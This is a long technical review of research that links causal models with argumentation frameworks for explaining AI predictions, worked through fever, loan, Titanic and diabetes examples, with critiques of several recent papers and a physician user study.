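Arguments *a*₄ and *a*₅ work because the patient has a fever and only the two viruses can cause it, so if one is ruled out, the patient must have the other.

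The framework's four stable extensions are {*a*₂, *a*₄}, {*a*₃, *a*₄}, {*a*₂, *a*₅} and {*a*₁, *a*₃, *a*₅}. A conclusion follows from the observation if every stable extension contains an argument for it. Only the last extension contains *a*₁, so the fever doesn't imply shortness of breath. The fever doesn't rule it out either, so shortness of breath is possible but not certain.

The stable extensions correspond one to one to the largest sets of assumptions that are consistent with the equations and the evidence, so the framework gives the same answers as ordinary logical reasoning with the same model and assumptions. None of the four extensions includes both viruses, because the method drops no more assumptions than the evidence requires. To allow for a double infection, an analyst has to add the assumption that each virus is present.

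Giving the patient ibuprofen is an intervention that replaces the equation for fever with "fever = false". Without the drug, the model predicts chills from shortness of breath, because shortness of breath implies covid, which causes fever and then chills. If the patient takes the drug, the model predicts no chills. The drug doesn't change whether the patient has covid or flu, whereas observing that a patient has no fever, without intervening, would rule out both.

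### Twin networks for counterfactuals

Judea Pearl, the computer scientist whose theory of causal models most of this work uses, gives three steps for answering questions such as whether a covid vaccine would have prevented a patient's fever. The first is to find the values of the outside variables that fit the evidence. The second is to set covid to false in the model, and the third is to predict fever in the changed model from the values found in the first step.

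Pearl's alternative, the twin network, needs only one query. It contains two copies of the equations, one for what happened and one for what would have happened, with the same outside variables in both. The analyst enters the fever in the first copy, sets covid to false in the second, and asks whether there is a fever in the second copy. Bengel and colleagues prove that, in their setting, this always gives the same answer as the three steps. They present it as a way to avoid listing all the values that fit the evidence, but that saving seems doubtful here because the stable extensions correspond to the same list.

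For the vaccine question, three arguments matter:

- There is no coronavirus, so the patient would have had a fever anyway.
- There is no influenza virus, so there is coronavirus.
- There is no coronavirus, so there is influenza virus.

The second argument attacks the other two, and the third attacks the second. One stable extension contains the first and third arguments, and the other contains only the second. The vaccine therefore may or may not have prevented the fever.

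If the patient is also short of breath, covid is certain. A new argument with the conclusion "coronavirus" needs no assumptions, and it defeats both arguments based on the assumption that the virus is absent. One extension remains, in which the vaccine would have prevented the fever. (The paper's formula for this result is missing a "not".) But this answer depends on the assumption that the patient doesn't also have influenza. If the analyst had left that open, the answer would again be "possibly". The framework helps here because it includes the assumption as a premise, which a doctor can see and dispute.

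### Adding probabilities

Counting extensions doesn't give a probability. Suppose that 10% of patients have the coronavirus, 20% have influenza and 30% are at risk, all independently. Then 28% of patients have a fever and 3% are short of breath, so the probability of shortness of breath given a fever is 0.03/0.28, or about 11%, even though shortness of breath appears in one extension out of four.

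In 2024, the same researchers published a probabilistic version that makes this calculation inside the framework. Each outside variable gets a probability, and each combination of the variables' values activates the arguments whose premises agree with it. The method adds up the probabilities of the combinations in which every stable extension supports the conclusion, then divides the total by the probability of the observation.

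Their example is a surfer who has drowned. Submersion requires a giant wave, with probability 0.8, and a strong current, with probability 0.5. Drowning has probability 0.6 overall, so

$$P(\text{submersion} \mid \text{drowning}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.5}{0.6} = \frac{2}{3}$$

The framework also gives reasons for and against a conclusion. The wave and the current explain why the surfer may have been submerged, and the most likely reason against it is that there was no strong current. The framework's probabilities provably always equal those from Pearl's own method, including for counterfactuals computed with a twin network.

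### Attack graphs as causal models

In *Argumentation and Causal Models in Human-Machine Interaction*, Munro, Bloch and colleagues (2022) mostly work in the opposite direction, from argumentation frameworks to causal models. They turn each argument in an attack graph into a variable that is true if the argument is accepted. The variable's equation makes it true when none of the argument's attackers is accepted. If an argument has no attackers, an outside variable determines whether it is accepted.

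They illustrate this with software that advises a man called Billy on whether he needs a PCR test for covid. "No symptoms" and "vaccinated" both attack "a PCR test is necessary". Aches attack "no symptoms", close contact with a case attacks "vaccinated", and loss of taste attacks both. The translation gives these equations:

- test = NOT no symptoms AND NOT vaccinated
- no symptoms = NOT aches AND NOT loss of taste
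- vaccinated = NOT loss of taste AND NOT close contact

The equations describe what causes someone to accept an argument, not what causes disease. The last equation, for example, makes sense only if "vaccinated" means "his vaccination is a good reason not to test". If it meant that he had been vaccinated, the equation would imply that losing his sense of taste undoes the vaccination.

The claimed equivalence covers causal models with true-or-false variables, no loops and no OR in any equation. Munro and colleagues prove that translating an attack graph into a causal model and back returns the original graph. They don't prove the reverse, and it fails even for simple models in this class. To turn a model into a graph, they draw an attack from one variable to another if setting the first to true and all the others to false makes the second false. If covid causes fever and fever causes chills,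 then setting covid to true and fever to false makes chills false, so covid attacks chills under this rule. The rule draws no link from fever to chills. Translating a model into a graph and back recovers the original model only if its equations make a variable true exactly when all its causes are false, as the equations produced from attack graphs do.

Fever has two possible causes, so it needs an OR and falls outside the class. So does Munro and colleagues' introductory example, in which a bottle shatters if either Suzy's or Billy's stone hits it. Adding a helper argument, such as "nothing is causing a fever", can solve this. Covid and flu each attack the helper, which attacks "fever". Any loop-free model with true-or-false variables can be rewritten this way, but this makes the graph larger.

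Abstract dialectical frameworks, a richer kind of framework, avoid the helpers by giving each argument its own acceptance condition, such as "covid or flu". Bochman, Cerutti and Rienstra note in the Journal of Applied Logics (2025) that structural equations can be read as such conditions. Bochman's *Abstract Dialectical Argumentation Among Close Relatives* translates these frameworks into the causal calculus, a logic of causal rules that also covers Pearl's models. His *Propositional Argumentation and Causal Reasoning* (2005) showed that one argumentation system is equivalent to a system of causal reasoning, though Munro and colleagues knew of no earlier work linking the two fields in this way.

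### What a translation can add

Translating a causal model into an argumentation framework adds no causal knowledge, so any advantage must come from how the framework presents the reasons or from tools that exist in only one of the two fields. Munro and colleagues suggest building an attack graph during a conversation and then converting it into a causal model, because causal definitions of explanation can allow for what the listener already considers possible.

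Two translations can give the same answers and still present very different reasons. Alice's bank fits the attack-only form if the variables are "woman" and "good credit":

- failed check = NOT woman AND NOT good credit
- loan = NOT woman AND NOT failed check

In the resulting graph, "she is a woman" attacks both "she failed the credit check" and "she gets the loan". Alice is a woman, so both arguments are rejected. The graph shows that her gender led to the refusal and that she never failed a check. Reinforcement could not produce this explanation, and nobody had to decide where the attacks should go. For the second bank, which checks credit first, the attacks come from her bad credit instead.

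The method of Bengel and colleagues handles Alice less well. If her gender and credit are the assumptions, it produces two arguments for the refusal, one from each. An argument records only its premises and conclusion, not the steps between them, so both banks get the same two arguments. There are no attacks, because no contradictions arise when all the inputs are known. The method is better suited to diagnosis, where the causes are uncertain, than to a lender's predictor with a complete application form. However, it gives two reasons for avoiding the restaurant with both faults, where reinforcement gave none.

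All these translations assume that everyone accepts the causal model, but in court people often dispute the causal link itself. Judges very often rely on causal generalisations that have exceptions, and Pisano, Prakken and colleagues (2025) use arguments to reason from these in *Modelling Cause-in-Fact in Legal Cases through Defeasible Argumentation*. Argumentation may add more in such cases than it does as another notation for equations that nobody questions.

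### The size of the framework

One objection is that a translated framework is too large to read. The fever example has only five equations, but its full framework has 15 arguments if each conclusion states that a single variable is true or false. That is three times as many as in the table above. Bengel and colleagues show only the arguments relevant to the question. The 2022 definition adds many more arguments because it also allows compound conclusions and counts different wordings of the same conclusion separately.

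The number of arguments can grow quickly. Suppose a lender asks for ten kinds of evidence and accepts either of two documents for each. An applicant who submits all twenty documents has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 minimal sets that satisfy the rule, and each set is a separate argument for approval. The resulting framework would be correct but too large to be practical to read.

Showing only the relevant arguments helps in the fever example but not in the loan example, where all 1,024 arguments are relevant. Two papers from 2026 describe ways to extract a short answer from a large framework. These methods could apply to translated causal models, though they weren't designed for them.

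### Which arguments caused the outcome

The simplest test for a cause is whether the outcome would not have happened without it. This "but-for" test gives the wrong answer when a backup exists. Suppose Suzy's stone breaks a bottle, but Billy's stone would have broken it if she hadn't thrown hers. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's theory of actual causality solves this problem by allowing some facts to be held fixed. Billy's stone did not hit the bottle. If that stays true and Suzy doesn't throw, the bottle doesn't break, so her throw was a cause.

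Liu, Shao and Liao (2026), in *Beyond But-for Test*, apply this definition to argumentation frameworks. They label each argument accepted, rejected or undecided, and write an equation that determines its label from those of its attackers. A set of labels is an actual cause of an argument's acceptance if it meets three conditions:

1. The labels and the acceptance both hold in the actual case.
2. Changing the labels, while holding some other arguments at their actual labels, makes the acceptance fail.
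3. No smaller part of the set would be enough.

The definition also works for rejected arguments. For Alice's loan, if "she failed the credit check" is held at rejected, her gender is a cause but her credit isn't. This matches the earlier analysis of the bank's equations.

The result is different when either of two factors is enough to produce the outcome. Liu and colleagues use a framework in which one argument attacks the conclusion and two others defend it by each attacking that attacker. Either defender is enough to protect the conclusion, so removing just one changes nothing, even if the other is held at its actual label. Only removing both defeats the conclusion, so the two defenders together are the cause, and neither is a cause alone. In the restaurant example with two faults, the cause of the group staying outside is likewise the misspelling and the pineapple together.

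Billy's PCR test shows how actual causes differ from the usual explanations in argumentation. Suppose he has aches, loss of taste and a close contact. The smallest sets of facts that are enough to justify a test are "loss of taste" alone and "aches and close contact". The actual causes are "aches and loss of taste" and "loss of taste and close contact", because removing either pair would make the test unnecessary. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method tracks necessity and not sufficiency.

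These answers are short but may be hard to find. In a framework of 15 arguments, each of the 14 other than the conclusion can be treated as a suspected cause, held fixed or left alone, which gives 3¹⁴, or about 4.8 million, combinations. Liu and colleagues leave algorithms and running-time analysis to future work.

Loops cause a more serious problem. The paper uses a weak version of the second condition, which requires the acceptance to fail in at least one consistent labelling after the change. In the fever example, the argument for shortness of breath already fails in three of the four stable extensions, so changing any argument meets the condition, even an unconnected one about the patient's eye colour. The paper's proof that every cause is connected to the conclusion does not seem to account for frameworks with several labellings. Liu and colleagues also define a strong version, which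 requires failure in every labelling, but leave it for later. It gives sensible causes in this example, including "at risk" and "coronavirus". For now, their method is much safer for loop-free graphs like Alice's than for the frameworks of Bengel and colleagues, in which competing assumptions attack each other.

### Why one conclusion and not another

Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Explanations in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks*, shorten explanations by comparing two conclusions. Their frameworks have supports, attacks and base scores. They calculate how much each argument contributes to the strength of each conclusion and subtract one from the other:

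$$\Phi_{\alpha \succeq \beta}(\gamma) = \phi_\alpha(\gamma) - \phi_\beta(\gamma)$$

Here *α* and *β* are the two conclusions, and *φ* can be any of several attribution scores, including Shapley values. A positive result means argument *γ* favours *α* over *β*.

In a small example, a classifier identifies a striped animal that eats plants. Both features support "zebra", which has a strength of 0.875. "Horse" and "tiger" each have one supporter and one attacker and stay at 0.5. If someone asks why the animal is a zebra and not a horse, stripes get a Shapley-based score of +0.44 and eating plants gets −0.06. The second score is slightly negative, although both animals eat plants, because support adds less to a conclusion that already has some.

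A medical example, which Yin and colleagues say has not been clinically validated, links symptoms to diagnoses and diagnoses to treatments. Antiviral therapy scores 0.356 and antibiotics score 0.237. Asthma counts against both treatments, so it barely affects the comparison between them. A raised white blood cell count hardly changes the antiviral score, but it is the symptom that most strongly favors antibiotics over antivirals, which would matter to a doctor choosing between the two.

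They also tested whether the comparison reveals bias. They took 5,278 COMPAS records and raised the risk label by one category for about 70% of the African-American defendants labeled low or medium risk. They then trained a small neural network on the altered data and converted it into a bipolar framework. For one African-American defendant whom the network rated as medium risk, race had the smallest score of the eight features, at −0.0175. When they asked why the rating was medium and not low, race had the largest score, at 0.2764. In 141 cases where changing only the defendant's race would lower the rating from medium to low, the average rank of race rose from 5.16 to 2.62.

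The planted bias explains much of this difference. It moved some people from low to medium and others from medium to high, so race had opposing effects on the medium rating and its score could be close to zero. Comparing medium with low avoids this problem. That helps an auditor who knows which ratings to compare, but the researchers had selected cases in which race determined which of those two ratings a person received.

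An analyst could get the same benefit without argumentation by subtracting the SHAP values for "low" from those for "medium", and Yin and colleagues did not compare their method with such a baseline. Their output is also a list of attribution scores, so it solves the size problem by hiding the attacks and supports that were supposed to improve on SHAP. They suggest that users can trace a high score back through the graph, as with the positive PCR test, which supports antivirals through one diagnosis and weakens antibiotics through another. They plan user studies to test whether contrastive explanations improve understanding.

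The method compares two conclusions about the same case. With suitable arguments, Alice could use it to ask why the bank refused her without a check but not after one. It could not explain why the bank refused her but approved her neighbour, because that comparison involves two applicants.

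## Causal discovery followed by argumentation on the Titanic and diabetes data

The translations in the last section start from a causal model that somebody has already written down. Most analysts have only a table of past cases. Salgado, Kendall and Ceberio (2026), in *Causal Discovery for Explainable AI*, estimate a causal graph from such a table, and in May 2026 they added a second stage that turns the graph into a bipolar argumentation framework. The full pipeline has five steps:

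1. Split each numerical feature into ranges, and give every range or category its own yes-or-no column.
2. Run a causal discovery algorithm on two versions of the columns and merge the two graphs.
3. Label each link a support or an attack by the sign of a correlation.
4. Convert the supports into further attacks.
5. Find the sets of arguments that can stand together, and present them as explanations.

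The researchers tried it on records of Titanic passengers and of patients with and without diabetes.

### What FCI can infer from a table

The algorithm in the second step is Fast Causal Inference, or FCI. Like the PC algorithm that Causal SHAP uses, it infers causal graphs from tests of statistical independence. Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes (2019), in *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models*, explain the reasoning with four abstract variables, which can stand for colds, pollen, sneezing and tissue use. Suppose that colds and pollen both cause sneezing, and that sneezing uses up tissues. FCI starts with a link between every pair and then reasons as follows:

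- Colds and pollen are independent, so they have no link.
- Among people who sneeze equally often, those with colds use no more tissues than the rest. The link between colds and tissues therefore goes, and so does the one between pollen and tissues.
- Colds and pollen were independent before anyone took sneezing into account. If sneezing were a step between them or a cause of both, they would have been related. So the arrowheads on both links point into sneezing.
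- The remaining link must run from sneezing to tissues. If tissues caused sneezing, colds and tissues would have been independent from the start.

Without the pollen column, FCI could not find any of these directions. Colds might cause sneezing, which then causes tissue use, or the chain might run backwards, or sneezing might cause both colds and tissue use. In all three graphs, colds and tissue use are independent once sneezing is held fixed, so independence tests cannot distinguish the graphs. FCI therefore returns a class of graphs, drawn as one graph with a circle at each edge end that the data leave undetermined.

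Even with the pollen column, the link between colds and sneezing keeps a circle at the colds end. Colds may cause sneezing, a hidden factor may cause both, or both may be true. A link with arrowheads at both ends means that a hidden factor causes both variables. The PC algorithm does not allow for hidden factors. Allowing for them requires more tests because the variables that separate a pair may then lie beyond its immediate neighbours, as *Comparison of strategies for scalable causal discovery of latent variable models* explains.

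FCI still needs two other assumptions. Under the Markov condition, a variable is independent of everything except its own effects once its direct causes are known. Faithfulness means that no independence is a coincidence. It would fail if a drug raised blood pressure by one route and lowered it equally by another. The drug and blood pressure would then look unrelated, and FCI would wrongly delete the link between them.

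The guarantees also hold only for very large samples. In smaller samples, a test can miss a real relation, and *Causal discovery methods in psychological research* warns that a single wrong test in the PC algorithm can affect the whole graph. FCI probably shares this weakness. The pipeline keeps a link only if the tests reject independence at the 0.01 level, which guards against false links but makes it easier to miss weak but real ones in a table of 891 rows. *Argumentative Causal Discovery* (2024) uses argumentation earlier, to learn the graph itself.

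### Ranges, columns and two encodings

The pipeline chooses the cut-offs between ranges to make the ranges as informative as possible about the outcome. For the Titanic data, this puts the line between young and old at 6.5 years. Ranges make explanations easier to read, but Glymour and colleagues note that turning continuous data into categories can erase traces of the causal process. One Titanic fare range runs from 10.48 to 74.38, so the fare can still vary when the range is held fixed. Even if class affected survival only through the fare, FCI could therefore find a direct link between class and survival.

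FCI here uses Fisher's z-test, which requires inverting a matrix, and this is impossible if some columns determine another. The columns for first, second and third class always add up to 1, so any two determine the third. Salgado and colleagues therefore run FCI once without the first category of each feature and once without the last.

Dropping a column solves the numerical problem but not a related causal one. FCI-based methods generally assume that no variable fixes the value of another. With one class column gone, a 1 for second class still guarantees a 0 for third class. The port and fare-range columns in the Titanic data have the same problem.

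Salgado and colleagues call the merging step majority voting, but their stated rule keeps any link that appears in at least one of the two graphs. They had little choice, because first class and third class each have a column in only one of the two runs, and requiring both runs to agree would delete every link to either class.

They also treat agreement between the two graphs as a sign of robustness, which it can't be for the diabetes data. The published ranges and the number of arguments imply that every measurement has exactly two ranges. For glucose, one run then uses a column for high values and the other a column for low values, which is 1 minus the first. Every correlation keeps its size, so every test gives the same result and FCI must return the same graph both times.

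Salgado and colleagues assume that outcomes do not influence features, so they do not allow FCI to draw an arrow from the outcome to a feature. The direction of an arrow between the two therefore comes from their assumption rather than from the data. This is safe for the Titanic, because surviving could not change anyone's sex or ticket. It is riskier for diabetes, which raises blood glucose. An arrow from glucose to diabetes makes sense if the outcome is a doctor's diagnosis, but points the wrong way if the outcome is the disease itself.

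### From correlations to attacks

Each link in the merged graph becomes a support if the correlation between its two columns is positive, and an attack if it is negative. The size of the correlation is the link's weight. Two ranges of the same feature exclude each other, so the pipeline adds attacks at full strength between them. The outcome becomes two opposing arguments, such as "survived" and "died".

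This step ignores much of what FCI found. FCI checks whether two columns stay related when others are held fixed, whereas an ordinary correlation holds nothing fixed. In an invented example, 90% of children and 60% of adults survived in first class, compared with 35% of children and 25% of adults in third. If 10 children travelled in first class and 90 in third, while the adults were split evenly, 40.5% of all children and 42.5% of all adults survived. Based on the ordinary correlation, being a child would count as an attack on survival, although children survived more often than adults in both classes.

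The framework now has supports and attacks, but the last step needs only attacks, so three composition rules convert it. Bistarelli, Mancinelli and colleagues used the same rules in an earlier tool (*Arg-XAI*, 2023). The weights below are invented.

1. **Supports chain together.** If "first class" supports "high fare" with weight 0.6, and "high fare" supports "survived" with weight 0.3, then "first class" supports "survived" with weight 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18.
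2. **A support followed by an attack makes an attack.** If "third class" supports "low fare" with weight 0.5, and "low fare" attacks "survived" with weight 0.2, then "third class" attacks "survived" with weight 0.10.
3. **A supporter attacks its target's attackers.** If "female" supports "survived" with weight 0.6, and "third class" attacks "survived" with weight 0.3, then "female" attacks "third class" with weight 0.6.

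The pipeline discards derived relations whose weight falls below a threshold, and it also removes correlations weaker than 0.05 before the conversion.

The multiplication in the first rule is correct for a simple linear chain, in which class affects survival only through the fare. Outside such chains it can give the wrong sign, because correlations of 0.6 and 0.3 allow the third correlation to be anywhere between about −0.58 and +0.94.

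The third rule is stranger because its attack runs in the opposite direction from the standard rule in argumentation theory for the same situation. *On the Semantics of Abstract Argumentation Frameworks* (2020) describes the deductive reading of support, under which accepting an argument commits one to everything it supports. Whatever defeats an argument must therefore also defeat its supporters. So if "female" supports "survived" and "third class" attacks "survived", then "third class" also attacks "female". *Rejecting Arguments Based on Doubt in Structured Bipolar Argumentation* (2026) gives the same definition and calls this a mediated attack.

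The direction can change which arguments are accepted. With only these three arguments, the pipeline's rule accepts "female" and "survived" and rejects "third class", while the standard rule accepts only "third class". Both rules make "female" conflict with "third class" because they treat a correlation as an implication. Even if most women survived, a passenger who died could still have been a woman.

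### Fifty possible worlds

The pipeline treats each attack as uncertain. An attack is present in some possible versions of the framework, called worlds, and absent from others, with a probability of being present proportional to its weight. Each uncertain attack doubles the number of worlds, so the researchers keep only the top 50.

Fifty worlds is very few if "top" means the most probable. Suppose a framework has 20 uncertain attacks, each with a probability of 0.3. A world contains six of them on average, but each attack is more likely to be absent than present, so the most probable world contains none. The 50 most probable worlds contain at most two attacks each and together cover about 1.2% of the probability. Selecting the top worlds would therefore remove most of the weak attacks that the earlier steps found.

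For each world, the pipeline computes the semi-stable extensions. *Extension-ranking Semantics for Abstract Argumentation* (2025) defines these as the complete extensions that settle as much as possible. An argument is settled if it is in the extension or if a member of the extension attacks it. An extension that settles every argument is stable. If a stable extension exists, the semi-stable extensions are exactly the stable ones.

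Stable and semi-stable extensions can differ when attacks form a loop. Let *x* attack *y*, *y* attack *z* and *z* attack *x*, and let a separate argument *p* attack *q*. No extension can settle the loop, so there is no stable extension, but {*p*} is semi-stable because it settles *p* and *q*. A framework with finitely many arguments always has a semi-stable extension because it has at least one complete extension and only finitely many to compare, an explanation that *On the Existence of Characterization Logics and Fundamental Properties of Argumentation Semantics* (2020) traces to Martin Caminada's work. The pipeline will therefore always return an extension, but it can be empty, as it would be for the loop alone.

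### The explanations for passengers and patients

| | Titanic | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 891 passengers | 768 patients |
| Features | 7 | 8 |
| Arguments before conversion | 17 | 17 |
| Supports | 15 | 13 |
| Attacks | 17 | 13 |
| Arguments after conversion | 18 | 18 |
| Attacks after conversion | 57 | 100 |

The conversion makes the framework much harder to read. The diabetes framework goes from 26 relations to 100, about a third of all the arrows possible between 18 arguments. The third rule is probably the main cause, because it makes every supporter of an argument attack all of that argument's attackers. For example, an outcome with five supporters and five attackers produces 25 new attacks.

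A reader would see only the extensions. The researchers present two as representative of the Titanic framework:

| Feature | Extension with "died" | Extension with "survived" |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | Male | Female |
| Class | Third | First |
| Fare | Below 7.133 | 10.481 to 74.375 |
| Age | Below 6.5 | Below 6.5 |
| Port | Cherbourg | Cherbourg |
| Siblings or spouses aboard | Included | Included |
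| Parents or children aboard | Included | Included |

They read the left column as a man in third class with a cheap ticket, and the right column as a woman in first class with a more expensive one. These are sensible accounts of who died and who survived, and the researchers link the second to the rule of "women and children first".

But four of the seven features are the same in both columns. Being under 6.5 years old appears in both explanations, so it can't explain why one passenger died and another lived. It also implies that the man in third class was a small boy, who should have benefited from the rule about children. The way the worlds were selected may be responsible. If young age was only weakly correlated with survival, its links would be missing from most of the top worlds, and "below 6.5" could then appear in an explanation of either outcome without conflict.

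Age is also missing for 177 passengers, or 19.9%, according to YData's *titanic report* (2024). Salgado and colleagues do not say how they handled these missing values.

The two diabetes extensions are closer to mirror images. In the one with diabetes, the patient has high values for seven measurements:

- glucose of at least 127.5
- insulin of at least 121
- a body mass index of at least 27.85
- skin thickness of at least 31.5
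- an age of at least 28.5
- at least seven pregnancies
- a score for family history of at least 0.528

In the other extension, all seven are below these cut-offs. Blood pressure is below 69 in both extensions, so the researchers' claim that every feature in the first has a conflicting counterpart in the second is not quite true.

An explanation that cites high glucose, high weight and a family history will seem reasonable to most doctors. But listing the values that are more common among people with diabetes would give a similar explanation without a graph.

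### A woman in third class

The third passenger in Hugging Face's copy of the records is Laina Heikkinen, a 26-year-old woman who boarded at Southampton. She travelled third class on a ticket that cost 7.925, and she survived. Neither published extension fits her. The survivors' extension includes her sex and the other includes her class, but neither includes her age, fare or port.

This problem follows from the third composition rule, so it isn't limited to one passenger. If "female" supports "survived" and "third class" attacks "survived", the rule makes "female" attack "third class". If "third class" supports "died" and "female" attacks "died", the rule also makes "third class" attack "female". An extension can't contain two arguments that attack each other, so no extension in a world with these attacks can describe a woman in third class. The same applies to a man in first class, and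 to any other combination of a feature that supports "survived" with one that attacks it.

Most people have some features on each side. For a woman in third class, a SHAP chart would probably show a positive bar for her sex and a negative one for her class, and the reader could see which was longer. The extensions provide two explanations, and neither matches her combination of features.

Restricting the framework to the arguments that are true of Heikkinen would not be enough. Even without the third rule, "female" would attack "died" and "third class" would attack "survived". Both outcomes would be rejected, because nothing would attack "female" or "third class". Extensions cannot represent one reason outweighing another, but a gradual semantics can. With strengths of 0.6 for "female" and 0.3 for "third class" and a base score of 0.5 for "survived", the rule from the loan example in the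 first section would give survival a strength of 0.65. The pipeline has such weights, but it uses them only to set the probability that each attack exists.

### An explanation of the data

The researchers present the pipeline as a way to explain why models make their predictions, but no step they describe runs a trained predictor. FCI is run on the recorded outcomes, the correlations come from the same table, and the extensions follow from those. If every link were right, the result would explain causes in the world, but it would have descriptive accuracy for a particular predictor only by coincidence.

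For their comparison with other methods, Salgado and colleagues trained a decision tree that was right about 82% of passengers and a random forest that was right about 84%. The pipeline would give the same explanation for both models, and for a predictor that used only the port of embarkation. When the forest wrongly predicts that a passenger died, the pipeline can give good reasons why such people survived, but it can't explain the forest's mistake.

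The paper's discussion of limits is more careful than its abstract. It describes the explanations as plausible hypotheses about predictions, not confirmed causal accounts. It notes that both datasets are small, that hidden factors such as wealth, diet and exercise may well affect them, and that nobody has checked the graphs against a known causal structure. The paper also leaves for later work measuring how well the explanations match a model's behaviour and testing whether they change correctly when a feature changes, though the second would be easy to do on a predictor.

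Running FCI on a predictor's outputs instead of the recorded outcomes would be a small change. Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020), in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, did this for image classifiers. In a simulation, they generated 5,000 images containing bars, circles and rectangles. The correct label depended only on vertical bars and circles, but rectangles often appeared with circles. They trained a neural network on the images, then gave FCI its predictions and a list of the shapes in each image, deliberately leaving out circles. FCI correctly identified vertical bars as a possible cause of the predictions. It also found that rectangles were related to the predictions only through a hidden factor, which was the missing circles.

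Sani and colleagues then applied the method to a network that classified birds into nine groups with 87% accuracy. Across 50 resampled versions of the data, wing shape and wing pattern were the most stable causes of the network's output. Identifying these features is an advantage over LIME and SHAP, which highlighted patches of pixels on the bird and could not show whether the network was using the wing's shape or its pattern. Sani and colleagues admit that they judged the results subjectively and have no expertise in birds. Their resampling is still a better check than a second encoding, because it shows how much the graph depends on which cases are in the data.

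Causal discovery is less necessary for explaining the Titanic predictors. Researchers can measure a feature's direct effect on the prediction without it, by changing "third class" to "first class" in a row of the table, for example, and rerunning the forest. It is much harder to edit a photograph so that only the wing pattern changes. FCI might still show how the Titanic features affect each other, for instance that class affects the fare.

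### Agreement with SHAP

The evidence for the pipeline is that its results match those of SHAP and a decision tree. On the Titanic data, SHAP ranks sex, class and age highest, and the tree splits on the same three. The researchers say these are also the features retained most consistently in the extensions.

The extensions don't support singling out sex, class and age as the retained features. If "retained" means that some value of the feature appears in both, all seven features qualify. If it means that the same value appears in both, age, the port and the two family features qualify, but sex and class do not.

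The diabetes comparison has the same flaw. SHAP ranks glucose, body mass index, pregnancies and age highest. The extensions include all four, but they would include any four, because each extension contains all eight measurements.

Part of the agreement with the tree comes from the binning. The pipeline chooses cut-offs that separate the outcomes as cleanly as possible, and decision trees choose their splits in much the same way, so both divide the patients at a glucose level of about 127.5 and an age of about 28.5.

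Closer agreement with SHAP would still not show that the pipeline improves on it. Salgado and colleagues criticise SHAP for capturing associations rather than causes. If they are right, matching SHAP's ranking is not evidence that the pipeline has found causes. Any improvement would have to appear where the two methods disagree, and confirming it would require an independent way to tell which is correct.

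Researchers studying text classifiers have made a similar point about comparing explanation methods. *Order in the Court* (2021) reports low agreement even between methods meant to approximate the same thing. The rankings from two approximations of SHAP had an average correlation of only 0.28. It concludes that without a known correct explanation, a correlation shows only that two rankings are similar, and it recommends that practitioners stop using agreement to evaluate explanations. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022) adds that there may be no single ideal explanation to agree with.

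Simulated data would give analysts a known answer to test the pipeline against. They could write the causal equations, train a predictor that ignores one of the causes, and check whether the pipeline recovers the equations, the predictor's behaviour or neither. Salgado and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested their causal discovery on simulated data.

### The same idea without causal discovery

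Comparing the causal method with Arg-XAI, the earlier tool by Bistarelli and colleagues, gives an estimate of what the causal step adds. Both methods split features into ranges, label relations by the sign of their correlation, apply the three composition rules and look for semi-stable extensions. But Arg-XAI has no causal discovery and instead starts with a relation in both directions between correlated features, then removes one direction for some pairs.

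Bistarelli and colleagues say they do this to detect causality, using conditional probabilities. If the probability of *A* given *B* is higher than that of *B* given *A*, they remove the arrow from *B* to *A*. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(A \mid B)}{P(B \mid A)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

so the test only asks which of the two is more common. The arrow that remains runs from the commoner feature to the rarer one. Fever is more common than flu, so this rule would make fever a cause of flu. FCI's independence tests are a much better basis for a causal arrow, even with all their assumptions.

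On the Titanic data, Arg-XAI produced 26 arguments with 48 supports and 131 attacks, and the conversion raised the number of attacks to 265. The newer pipeline had 32 relations before conversion and 57 attacks after it. A patient reader could check 32 relations, but not Arg-XAI's original 179. The newer pipeline has fewer relations partly because it has fewer arguments, and partly because FCI deletes relations between features that are correlated only through others.

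The explanations barely changed, however. This is Arg-XAI's extension for a survivor next to the newer one:

| Feature | Arg-XAI | With causal discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | Female | Female |
| Class | First | First |
| Fare | At least 10.4812 | 10.481 to 74.375 |
| Port | Cherbourg | Cherbourg |
| Age | Below 0.96 | Below 6.5 |
| Siblings or spouses aboard | 1 | Included |
| Parents or children aboard | 1 | Included |

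Arg-XAI's extension has the same problem with age. Bistarelli and colleagues noticed that the age argument had no connection to survival and left it out of the diagram they showed to users. The diagram is a tree with survival at the root and the features that support it below. Each opposing feature is defeated by another, as when being female defeats being male. The tree is easier to follow than a list, but saying that a woman survived because she was not a man explains little.

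They also checked the extension against LIME, using a 24-year-old woman in first class. LIME gave the most weight to her sex and class, which are both in the extension. Her age contradicts the extension, which describes a baby.

The comparison between the two tools is rough because they use different ranges and different numbers of arguments. A proper test would replace only FCI's graph with the plain correlations and keep the ranges, rules and selection of worlds the same. On the evidence so far, causal discovery made the graph smaller and its arrows easier to defend, but the explanation for a passenger would have been almost the same without it.

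## Physicians judging explanations of a diagnosis

Salgado and colleagues compared their diabetes explanations with SHAP and a decision tree, but did not check them with doctors. In *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support*, Liedeker, Sanchez-Graillet and colleagues (2025) asked eight physicians from two German hospitals to judge three kinds of argument for a diagnosis. The patients had all suddenly lost consciousness. The cause could be an epileptic seizure, a syncope (a faint) or a psychogenic seizure, which resembles an epileptic one but has psychological causes.

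These patients have often recovered by the time a doctor sees them, so the diagnosis depends heavily on descriptions of the attack. Because a single symptom is rarely conclusive, doctors combine several weak reasons for one diagnosis with reasons against the other two. Argumentation should suit this kind of reasoning well.

### Three arguments for one diagnosis

The predictor was a Bayesian network with 36 yes-or-no variables in three layers. Its arrows ran from risk factors to diseases and from diseases to symptoms. The researchers sorted the variables into layers by hand and estimated the probabilities from 32 outpatient letters and an earlier survey of 300 patients.

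The explanations do not show the arrows. LIME picked out the features that mattered most to a prediction, and a counterfactual search found changes that would have led to a different diagnosis. The researchers then put the features, two at a time, into sentence templates. The examples below are for a patient with syncope.

| Argument | Template | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution-based | Because of A and B, the patient most likely has X. | The attacks happen only while standing or walking, and lying down helps, so this is very likely syncope. |
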